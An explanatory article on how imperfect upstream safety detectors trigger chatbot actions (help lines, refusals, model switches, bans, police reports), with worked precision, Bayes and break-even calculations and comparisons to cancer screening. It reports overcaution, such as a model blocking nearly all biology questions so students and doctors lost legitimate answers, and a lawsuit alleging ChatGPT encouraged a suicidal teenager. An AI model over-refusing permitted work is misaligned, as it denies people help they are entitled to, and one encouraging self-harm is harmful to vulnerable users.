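# Harms from AI interventions triggered by imperfect upstream classifiers

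## From a detector's flag to an automated action

Many AI products make decisions in two stages. First, a system checks a message, an account or a person's data for some condition, such as suicidal intent or an attempt to build a weapon. Engineers usually call this system a classifier; this section calls it a detector, and its positive decision a flag. The flag then triggers an action. A chatbot might show a help line, contradict the user or decline to answer, or the company behind it might close the account and contact the police. If a second AI system carries out the action, it is called the acting model. Detectors make mistakes, and an action that helps someone in danger can harm a person who was flagged by mistake.

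### One pipeline, stage by stage

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho et al., 2026), for example, describes a safety layer for mental health support that fits around a general-purpose chatbot. Sword Health developed the layer and employs most of the paper's authors.

The detector first receives each user message along with the earlier turns of the conversation, because a remark that looks harmless alone can mean something else after earlier ones. Some products also check text from outside the conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A flag can therefore come from text the user never typed, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

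The detector then scores the message, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The Areias detector, a small language model with four billion parameters, sorts each message into safe, self-harm or harm to others. Many detectors also report the score behind such a decision. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a general-purpose detector, describes a score between 0 and 1 for each category of content, plus a yes-or-no flag. Content is flagged when its score is above the threshold. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Whoever sets the threshold chooses whether the detector will miss more true cases or raise more wrong flags. Areias and colleagues tuned their detector to catch as many true cases as possible and used a second model to weed out wrong flags.

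That second model is a confirmatory test, a more accurate check between the flag and the action, which many pipelines lack. In this pipeline, a larger reasoning model rereads each flagged message and dismisses flags on figures of speech, accounts of past events with no sign of present risk, and academic discussion of violence.

If the flag survives, the detector's side passes information to the acting model. In this design, the hand-off is a written directive inserted into the chatbot's prompt. It specifies what the reply should contain and, for ambiguous signals, calls for a clarifying question first. A hand-off can contain much less, such as only a yes or a score, or it can include history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT can draw on in later ones.

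Areias and colleagues tested the whole system, including the chatbot's reply, on simulated patients, and licensed psychologists graded the replies. The estimated chance of a proportionate safety response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. But the psychologists graded replies only in conversations where they had found risk themselves, so no one graded what the chatbots said in the roughly one in seven safe conversations that the system flagged.

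The last stage is later review, if there is one. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 real conversations with the company's mental health chatbot, Ash. When a flag is confirmed, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources and is monitored more closely for up to five turns. For the audit, a separate language model judged each stored conversation four times, and clinicians read the conversations that it had flagged but the live detector had not. At first, one vote out of four was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians. Of the 276 they read, 45 contained real suicidal or self-harm content. The team could not keep reviewing so many false alarms, so it required three votes for the second batch, in which 35 of 68 were real. It chose that threshold without working out how much harm a wrong flag does compared with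 a missed case. Few other commercial thresholds probably have a better basis.

### Why companies build them

The most obvious reason to use a detector is volume. ChatGPT handles hundreds of millions of interactions, far too many for staff to read, but a small detector can check each one within the few seconds a user will wait for a reply. It is also cheap, and OpenAI gives its moderation detector to developers for free.

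A crude detector can also let a company release a powerful model sooner. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because the company judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew that the detector would catch many legitimate users, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut the biology interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Avoiding the delay is a reasonable argument for using a crude detector, at least for a while, but it meant that students and doctors had harmless questions blocked so that everyone else could use the model earlier.

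Some pipelines exist because the law requires them. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal expressions and referring the user to crisis services. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) sets a similar rule and, from July 2027, requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Operators don't have to report how many referrals went to people who were in no danger, so a high count could mean that many people were helped or that the detector was badly tuned.

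### Counting right and wrong flags

Stamatis and colleagues also published the counts that one needs to grade a detector. They drew 600 of the Ash conversations at random and had clinicians label them without seeing any machine output. They then compared the labels with the flags of the audit's language model, counting a flag when at least three of its four runs agreed. (Ash's live detector is a different system, and these figures do not describe it.)

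| | Suicidal or self-harm content present | Content absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| No flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

All the basic measures come from this table.

- The base rate, or prevalence, is how common the condition is among everything the detector examines: 6 in 600, or 1%.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that draw a flag: 6 of 6, or 100%.
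- Specificity is the share of non-cases that draw no flag: 589 of 594, or 99.2%.
- A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on someone or something without the condition. There are 5, so the false-positive rate is 5 in 594, about 0.8%.
- Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right: 6 of 11, or 55%.

The same five mistakes account for both the 0.8%, which makes the detector look nearly perfect, and the 55%, which means that almost half of the flagged conversations should not have been flagged. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, sensitivity and specificity stay fairly stable for a given test, while precision changes with the base rate. The perfect sensitivity is also somewhat uncertain, because it is based on six cases and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%.

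This is why a detector's precision on a test set may not carry over to real traffic. About three quarters of the simulated conversations in the Areias study contained risk. The proportion is far smaller in real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same detector would have far lower precision there, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

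A single detector's quality also varies with the type of content it flags. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for the company's moderation detector, a number up to 1 that summarises how well precision holds up as the threshold drops to catch more cases. On 2024 test data, the detector scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment. A developer who attaches the same automatic action to every category is treating flags of quite different reliability alike.

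### What a flag can set off

The actions below run roughly from mild to severe.

- An added help line. Claude's crisis banner comes from a detector separate from Claude itself. The user can dismiss it, and it has no consequences for the account. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* makes the case for tolerating false alarms here: the company would rather offer support nobody needed than miss someone who did.
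- A correction. The acting model contradicts something the user believes. In a sample reply that OpenAI published, ChatGPT answers a frightened user who thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and says gently that no outside force can do this. A model can apologise for a mistaken correction, but the person has already read it.
- A refusal, or a blocked reply. The user can rephrase and try again, at the cost of some time and perhaps of the answer.
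- A fallback, which is an automatic switch from the model the user chose to a less capable one. Claude announces the switch and the user can go back, though the same message may set it off again. OpenAI has also announced switches in the other direction: OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the person had picked.
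- A ban. The measures in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* range from warnings to the termination of an account. A successful appeal reverses them, but it can't give back the time without access.
- An alert to someone close. ChatGPT users can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify after a human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) concedes that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. Nobody can make the contact forget it.
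- A report to the police, which OpenAI makes, after human review, when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). This is the hardest to take back, because what happens next is up to the police.

The last two are forms of escalation, the passing of a case to someone with more power to act. Less severe actions are not always easier to undo. The correction is only a few sentences in a chat window, but there is no button to remove it. People also can't undo an action they don't know about. A Claude user sees a notice that the model has changed, while someone talking to the Areias chatbot sees a more careful reply with no sign that a flag caused it.

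### Four ways to hurt someone

A wrong flag is the obvious source of harm. For example, a user says that a deadline is killing them, the detector flags this as suicidal intent, and the chatbot asks whether they are safe.

A flag can also be correct when the content is harmless, as when a violence detector flags a war film. This resembles overdiagnosis in medicine, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm if left alone. According to Anthropic's published protocol, its crisis detector is designed to flag fiction centred on suicide and people asking how to help someone else, as well as personal distress. The detector is therefore working as designed when a novelist gets the banner. Making it more accurate wouldn't help the novelist; only a narrower definition of the target or a gentler action would.

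A correct flag can still lead to a bad action, one that does either too much or too little. In the most serious known case, the action did too little. OpenAI's abuse detection systems identified the account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. DW reported that the company banned the account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised to the town.

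Finally, the detector can miss a case. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the detector underestimated its severity. In the Ash audit, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal or self-harm content that the live detector had missed. Even without a flag, the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. This is somewhat reassuring about missed cases, and it is a reason not to make the acting model wholly dependent on the detector.

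Most of what follows concerns wrong flags. When a condition is rare, they can easily outnumber the right ones, and they affect people who gave no real cause for action. If the acting model receives only the flag, it is also badly placed to detect the error.

Reducing one of the other three harms can worsen another. Raising the detector's threshold removes true cases along with false alarms. One example comes from a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. According to the complaint, as summarised by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. A 90% threshold would have discarded about 94% of those flags. Lowering the threshold would not be enough either, since the dispute is largely about how ChatGPT replied. The suit accuses ChatGPT of encouraging him,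 while OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. Softening the action for everyone spares people flagged by mistake, but it may leave someone in real danger with only a banner.

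## How often a flag is right, and how often it needs to be

Suppose a detector checks a chatbot's 1,000,000 weekly users for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% implies that 1,500 of them show such signs. Assume the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Both rates are illustrative, but the specificity is close to the 99.2% that Stamatis and colleagues measured.

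The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, so the precision is about 12%. A company that acted on every flag would reach more than seven people by mistake for each person it meant to reach.

### Bayes' rule

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a condition after a piece of evidence, in this case a flag:

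precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all users who have the condition and get a flag (0.135%), and the denominator is the share who get a flag whether or not they have it (1.13%).

Odds are often easier to work with because they separate the quality of the detector from how common the condition is among users. Before any flag, the odds that a given user has the condition are about 1 to 666. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% ÷ 1% = 90. The odds after a flag are therefore about 1 to 7.4. The flag is strong evidence, but the condition is so rare that most flagged users don't have it.

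For a condition this rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. A detector that caught all 1,500 people would have a precision of only 13%, while one that still caught 1,350 but had a false-positive rate of 0.1% would reach 57%. Precision also depends on what the detector looks for and whether it judges users or single messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector for those signs with the original error rates would have a precision of 6%. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking appear in 0.05% of messages, so if a detector judged single messages with those error rates, 4% of its flags would be correct.

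OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. (A test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about once in 100 flags.) The company tolerates some false positives because otherwise its system would miss too many unsafe conversations. That is a good reason to accept some wrong flags, but OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote how many it accepts, and the right number depends on what happens to the people flagged.

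The base rate is uncertain because estimating it also requires an imperfect detector. In the running example, counting flags would suggest that 1.13% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI warns that with conditions this rare, small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

Predicting what people will do is harder than detecting what they have written, so a flag for suicidal planning can be right about a conversation and still be a poor prediction of an attempt. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled studies of predictive algorithms and found likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10, compared with 90 in the running example. If such an algorithm tried to predict suicide within a year in the general population, at most 0.1% of its flags would be right. Among people who had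 just left hospital after harming themselves, 53% to 66% of its flags for further self-harm would be right. These figures may be too high, since *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) cites a review that assessed 35 suicide prediction studies and rated each one either at high risk of bias or not accurate enough.

### Why test scores overstate precision

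Most test sets, like the simulated conversations in the Areias study, contain a far higher share of true cases than real traffic does, because a random sample would contain too few to learn much from. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) calculates how this affects precision for tools that check academic papers for invented references. About 54% of the references in its main test set were false. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, caught 84% of these but also flagged 41% of the correct references. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.77, which implies a precision of about 71% on the test set. *HALLMARK* takes 2% as a realistic share of false references in conference submissions. At that base rate, GPT-5.1's precision would be 4.0%, meaning that about 24 of every 25 flags would be false accusations.

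The test score can also put detectors in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.63, lower than GPT-5.1's, because it missed half of the false references. But it wrongly flagged only 10% of the correct ones, and at a 2% base rate its precision would be 9.3%, more than double that of GPT-5.1. It still isn't the better tool for every purpose. Kim and colleagues recommend a low false-positive rate where reviewers are short of time, and high sensitivity where a missed fabrication does far more harm than a false alarm or where people check every flag anyway.

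Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can hide the difference completely. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them synthetic. Their best single detector and their combined system, which merged five scores into one, both had an accuracy of 94.7%. The combined system missed fewer fakes, but it wrongly flagged 6.6% of the real photographs, against 0.7% for the single detector. Bayes' rule then gives very different precisions once synthetic images are rare:

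| Share of images that are synthetic | Precision, best single detector | Precision, combined system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test set) | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 11.4% | 1.4% |

Letting a detector reason before it answers may not help much. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested a small language model that wrote out its reasoning first, and found good overall accuracy but a false-positive rate of 15.3% on safety detection. At that rate, the detector in the running example would wrongly flag about 153,000 people. The model's confidence also rose as it reasoned, often to near certainty, even when the content was safe. A stricter threshold does little to remove such confident mistakes, and it also removed many true cases.

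### How repeated checks add up

The running example counts each user once a week, but many detectors check every message. If the false-positive rate for one message is q, a person without the condition gets through n independent messages with no flag with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, a user who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and a user who sends 100 has about a 10% chance. To match the running example's 1% per week for someone who sends 100 messages a week, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% per message. Even at 1% per week, the chance of a false flag within a year would be 41%, if each week's errors were independent.

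False flags cluster by user. A crime novelist may set off the detector every day, while someone who asks about spreadsheets may never do so. As a result, fewer people get a false flag than the formula predicts, but those who do tend to get many.

If a company waited for three flags within the 1,000 messages before acting, the 63% would fall to 8%, assuming independent errors, although the novelist would still reach three quickly. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that much stricter rules also fail more often than people would expect. In its example, a system compares each person with 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But any 15 matches trigger a flag, and an innocent person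 matches five indicators on average, so the system flags about 226 in every million innocent people. People who generate more data tend to match more indicators, and by the same calculation, someone who averages 7.5 matches is about 45 times as likely to be flagged as someone who averages five.

A better remedy is to measure the error over the whole conversation. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a safe conversation as one false alarm if the detector flags it at any point, and choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a target. This accounts for the detector's many chances to be wrong in a conversation, at least in conversations like the ones used to set the threshold. It does not limit how many false flags one user gets across many conversations.

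### The precision an action needs

Whether 12% is too low depends on the action. Let B be the benefit of acting on someone who has the condition, compared with not acting, and let H be the harm of acting on someone who doesn't have it, compared with leaving that person alone. If a share p of the flags is right, acting on a flag does p × B of good on average and (1 − p) × H of harm. The two are equal when

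p = H ÷ (H + B)

This is the break-even precision, below which acting does more harm than good. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

The break-even precision depends only on the ratio of B to H. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out, for instance, that a break-even precision of 5% means leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The running example has 7.4 wrong flags for each right one, so acting is worthwhile if B is more than 7.4 times H.

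Here are illustrative values for three actions, where 1 is the harm of showing a help-line message to someone who doesn't need it.

| Action | H | B | Break-even precision | Worthwhile at 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-line message | 1 | 50 | 2% | Yes |
| Fallback | 10 | 40 | 20% | No |
| Police visit | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | No |

B includes only the benefit that the action adds, so it is easy to overestimate. For instance, the Ash chatbot offered crisis resources in nearly all the confirmed cases that its detector missed, so a banner would have added little. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that if the condition is defined partly by the outcome that the action should prevent, the formula counts that outcome twice. In the running example, the 12% is the chance that a user shows signs of suicidal planning, so B must be the average benefit to everyone who shows such signs, including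 those who would never have made an attempt.

Some published break-even values are very low. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic study of suicide prediction in US primary care. To be cost-effective, a programme of safety planning and telephone calls needed a precision of only 0.8% in predicting suicide attempts, and cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, needed 1.7%. These figures show that acting on a detector's flags can be worthwhile even when most of them are wrong. But cost-effectiveness weighs spending against health, and an unneeded offer of a phone call is probably much easier on someone than an unneeded police visit.

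Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue in *Pokorny's complaint* that risk prediction is no practical basis for preventing suicide. They start from a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were wrong. A precision of 3.7% would still meet the economic study's standard, so the error rate alone is a weak objection. A stronger objection is that more than half of the suicides in Pokorny's study happened in the low-risk group, which a service that reserved its best care for flagged patients would have failed. They want mental health services to offer every patient an adequate standard of care instead.

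### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and colleagues developed in 2006, makes it possible to compare such policies on one scale. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula, in which n is the number of people and t is the break-even precision:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

The last factor, H ÷ B, converts wrong flags into the same units as right ones. The factor is 1/50 for the help-line message, so the 9,985 wrong flags cancel out about 200 of the 1,350 right ones. The net benefit is about 1,150 per million users, equivalent to finding 1,150 true cases with no false alarms. For the fallback, the factor is 1/4, so each wrong flag cancels out a quarter of a right one and the net benefit is about −1,150 per million users.

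Analysts compare these results with two policies that need no detector, acting on nobody (which has a net benefit of zero) and acting on everybody. Because people disagree about H and B, analysts also repeat the calculation over a range of break-even values. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does this for tools that screen for opioid misuse, with values from 5% to 50%.

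Nielssen and colleagues propose something close to acting on everybody. In the running example, this would reach the 150 people the detector missed but also bother another 988,515 who don't need help, so it beats the detector only if B is more than about 6,600 times H. That may well be true of a small permanent link to a help line, but it is hard to believe of a pop-up that interrupts a conversation.

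### Problems with the rule

The break-even formula adds up benefits and harms as though one person received them all. This is often reasonable in medicine, because a patient who doesn't know beforehand whether the test will find a real disease can decide whether to take the gamble. In the running example, however, 1,350 people may benefit while 9,985 others bear the harm. If errors fall at random, a defender of the rule can argue convincingly that every user faced both possibilities at the start and might well have agreed to the detector. The argument is much less convincing for the novelist who gets a flag every week and was never in danger. If the detector looks for threats of violence, a correct flag mainly benefits the potential victims, so the users who risk a wrong flag may gain nothing directly.

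People also weigh the same outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor to the formula to represent how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. A patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the weight needs twice the probability of disease before treatment makes sense. With a chatbot, the company usually chooses the weights for all users.

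The values are hard to measure. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls measuring them impossible in most applications. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with health care experience when they would treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis. When one group listed the harms and weighed them against each other, its threshold was 51%. When the students judged descriptions of individual patients, their answers implied a threshold of 36%. Two groups used the same weighing method for a change of HIV treatment and got thresholds of 24% and more than 40%.

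Those were mostly trained doctors judging medical treatments, and researchers have at least measured what false alarms do to patients. An estimate for a police visit triggered by a chat message could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If B were 20,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even precision would fall from 33% to below 5%, and the visit would be worthwhile at 12%. If visits on balance hurt people in a suicidal crisis, B would be negative and no precision would be high enough. The table above shows which assumptions the decision depends on, but it isn't enough to decide whether to send the police.

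When a correct flag could prevent a catastrophe, B can be large enough to justify acting on flags that are nearly always wrong. Suppose that refusing a legitimate user does one unit of harm, while a successful weapon would do a million. If every correct refusal prevented such a weapon, the break-even precision would be about one in a million. Anthropic's wide safety margin for biology questions follows this logic, and there are good reasons for it, since a single missed case could do more harm than all the wrong refusals combined. But B also depends on how likely a refusal is to prevent the catastrophe. Many people with bad intentions would fail anyway, and others would find the information elsewhere. If only one in 10,000 correct refusals prevents a catastrophe, B falls to 100 and the break-even precision rises to about 1%.

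A large enough B could also justify excessive actions, such as reporting every flagged user to the police or refusing to discuss the subject with anyone. It is more sensible to look for the least harmful action that would achieve most of the benefit. The formula compares only acting with not acting, but a second check before acting is often better than acting immediately or not acting at all.

### Setting a threshold that holds

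Overall precision can hide large differences between groups of flags. Suppose that 1,500 of the 11,335 flags in the running example have high scores and that 900 of these are right. The other 9,835 have lower scores, and 450 of them are right. Precision is then 60% in the high-scoring group and below 5% in the low-scoring one. If the break-even precision is 20%, a fallback does net good in the high-scoring group and net harm in the other. Someone who looked only at the overall precision of 12% would reject the fallback for both groups.

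To use scores in this way, a company needs them to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the messages that score 0.6 should be true cases. Calibration holds only for a particular base rate. If a detector's scores are calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of true cases and non-cases, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in that set. At a base rate of 0.15%, a message with the same score has about a 1.3% chance of being a true case. Anyone who still reads the score as a 90% chance overestimates the probability by a factor of nearly 70.

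Conformal threshold-setting guarantees less, but its guarantee can be proved. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used it to detect phishing and other unwanted email. They scored 2,000 known legitimate emails. For each new email, they counted how many of the 2,000 scored at least as high, added one and divided by 2,001. If the result was 1% or less, the system flagged the email. The proof assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new legitimate emails could be shuffled among the 2,000 without changing anything statistically. A new legitimate email is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the system flags it at most 1% of the time.

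Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with ordinary tuning on a validation set. Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different scores, which left few places to put a threshold, and ordinary tuning for a 1% false-positive rate produced a rate of 4.0%. The conformal threshold doesn't make a detector better at telling phishing from legitimate mail. It lowered the false-positive rate to 0.8%, but sensitivity fell from 94% to 88%. With GPT-4o, sensitivity fell from 89% to 56%, and Bista and colleagues would reject that detector for a 1% target.

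The guarantee covers the false-positive rate but not sensitivity, precision or fairness between groups. The detector in the running example meets a 1% target exactly, and 88% of its flags are still wrong. A company that wants a particular precision has to work backwards from the base rate to find the false-positive rate it needs. To reach the fallback's 20% precision with 1,350 right flags, it can have at most 5,400 wrong ones, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.54%. The stricter threshold would probably also lose some of the 1,350 right flags, which would lower the limit further.

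Schirmer and colleagues offer two guarantees on the false-alarm rate. The weaker one keeps the rate below the target on average, across all the sets of examples a developer might have drawn to set the threshold. The stronger one keeps it below the target for a chosen share of those sets, such as 95%, but requires a stricter threshold. Both guarantees held in tests on conversations in which people tried to draw harmful replies from a model, but the detector caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

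These guarantees weaken or fail when the traffic changes. Bista and colleagues set a threshold using legitimate mail from one archive and tested it on another, and one detector's false-positive rate reached 2.1%, twice the target. In theory, if the distribution of legitimate traffic shifts by some amount, measured by total variation distance, the limit on the false-positive rate rises by the same amount. A shift of five percentage points could raise the rate in the running example from 1% to 6%, which would lower the precision to about 2%. If only the base rate changes, the false-positive guarantee still holds, but the precision changes.

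Measured shifts are often larger than that. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set thresholds on a benchmark and then applied them to about 1,000 ordinary conversations. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set its threshold, while two others flagged none. In the citation study, the false-positive rate of GPT-5.1 rose from 41% to 76% on recent papers, most likely because the model treated unfamiliar references as invented. A detector that makes this error will get worse as new papers are published. The image detectors that Singh and colleagues tested did no better than chance on a second set of 80 screenshots. That sample was small, and the researchers later noticed that the real and synthetic faces in their first test differed in file compression, so the detectors may have been responding to compression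 in that test rather than to signs of AI generation.

Sometimes the detector itself changes. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 twice on the same references, using a hosted service. It wrongly flagged 7% of the correct references in May 2026 and 15% in September.

A company therefore has to keep measuring precision and sensitivity after launch. Precision is fairly easy to check. In the running example, reviewers could estimate it to within about five percentage points by labelling 200 randomly chosen flags. Sensitivity is much harder to check, because only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case.

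## What medical screening shows about harm after a false alarm

Cancer screening programmes can count most of their missed cases, because a cancer that a test misses is usually diagnosed later. Denmark gives every resident a personal number that links test results to hospital records. Njor, Andersen and colleagues used these records to follow 531,828 people for two years after a stool test for bowel cancer (*The optimal cut-off value in fit-based colorectal cancer screening*, 2021).

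| | Cancer within two years | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 2,086 | 33,496 | 35,582 |
| Negative test | 461 | 495,785 | 496,246 |
| Total | 2,547 | 529,281 | 531,828 |

The test had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 94%. Only 5.9% of people with a positive result had cancer, about half the precision of the suicide detector in the running example. Denmark still offers the test to everyone aged 50 to 74, mostly because of what happens after a positive result.

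### From invitation to result

Denmark's colorectal cancer screening programme posts a test kit to each person every two years and sends a reminder after six weeks to anyone who hasn't taken part. The person returns a small stool sample, and a laboratory measures the blood in it. Tumours often bleed, but so do haemorrhoids. According to *Nationwide participation in FIT-based colorectal cancer screening in Denmark*, if the amount of blood reaches the threshold, the programme invites the person to a colonoscopy, with an appointment already booked within 14 days.

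Before a colonoscopy, the patient empties their bowel with a laxative. A doctor then passes a camera through the bowel and can remove growths and send them to a laboratory. The patient must have the results within seven days. *Factors associated with negative colonoscopy in participants* (Hansen, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) reports that someone with a clear colonoscopy is not invited again for eight years.

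Of the people with a positive stool test, 5.8% had cancer, 31.3% had adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and 62.9% had a false positive. *Psychosocial consequences of receiving false-positive colorectal cancer screening results* (Toft, Kaae and colleagues, 2019) cites these figures from the programme's 2016 report. The 62.9% includes people with benign polyps. Hansen and colleagues counted every adenoma, however small, as a real finding. By that standard, only 36.8% of colonoscopies in the first full round found nothing. Njor and colleagues counted only cancer, which makes 94% of the positive results false.

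The definition of a false alarm matters because removing an adenoma can prevent a cancer. Njor and colleagues cite estimates that 25% to 40% of advanced adenomas become cancer within ten years. Many people who were flagged but didn't have cancer therefore still benefit from the colonoscopy.

Errors in this programme are also more common in some groups than others. Among people who already had a condition that causes bleeding, such as haemorrhoids, 60% of colonoscopies found nothing, compared with 35% among everyone else. Like the crime novelist who keeps setting off a violence detector, these people test positive because of something harmless that they can't easily change.

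Njor and colleagues also calculated that lowering the threshold from 100 to 80 nanograms of haemoglobin per millilitre would find about 4% more cancers and require 13% more colonoscopies. Raising it to 125 would avoid 11% of the colonoscopies but miss 3% of the cancers and 8% of the adenomas. A common rule for choosing a threshold gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. In Denmark, though, one percentage point of sensitivity is about 25 cancers, while one point of specificity is about 5,000 unnecessary referrals. The equal-weight rule would put the threshold at 45 and require 24 colonoscopies for each cancer found. Njor and colleagues leave each country to decide how many colonoscopies per cancer are acceptable.

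### How many people get a false alarm

Counting false alarms from a single round of screening understates how many people a programme affects. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analysed almost three million mammograms from 903,495 American women. They counted a false positive when a radiologist called a woman back and she was not diagnosed with breast cancer within a year or before her next screening.

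| Chance of at least one false positive in ten years | Older 2D mammography | Newer 3D mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Screening every year | 56.3% | 49.6% |
| Screening every two years | 38.1% | 35.7% |

The formula for repeated checks works well for mammograms. The older machines produced a false positive in 8.2% of annual mammograms, and at that rate 57.5% of women would have at least one false positive in ten independent tests. Screening every two years instead of every year prevented more false positives than switching to the newer machines did, but it also gives a tumour more time to grow between tests.

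The chance of a false alarm varies widely between women. Among those in their forties who had annual 3D screening, the ten-year chance was 31% for women with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for women with extremely dense ones. The chance also varies by country. In Norway, where women have a mammogram every two years from 50 to 69, the cumulative risk is 23%.

### Distress, weeks and years later

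Toft and colleagues held group interviews with 16 people who had received a false positive in the Danish bowel screening programme. One woman said of the letter, "I had already died… Several times." Others had hardly worried, though some of them had seen the shock on their relatives' faces. Some families opened champagne after a clear colonoscopy. One woman was still anxious more than a year later whenever she noticed a change in her stool. A man who had been relieved by his result began to doubt it when he was invited to another colonoscopy in two years. Only 16 of the 80 people invited came, so the interviews give a good idea of the range of reactions but not of how common each was.

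*Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) followed 272 Danish women with false positives, 174 with breast cancer, and 864 with normal mammograms who were screened at the same clinics on the same days. The women answered a questionnaire about 12 possible effects of screening, such as anxiety and poor sleep, up to five times over three years. Anxiety was scored from 0 to 18, and the table gives the difference from women with normal results.

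| | False positive | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final diagnosis | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| 6 months after it | 1.08 | 3.68 |
| 18 months after it | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 3 years after it | 0.87 | 2.19 |

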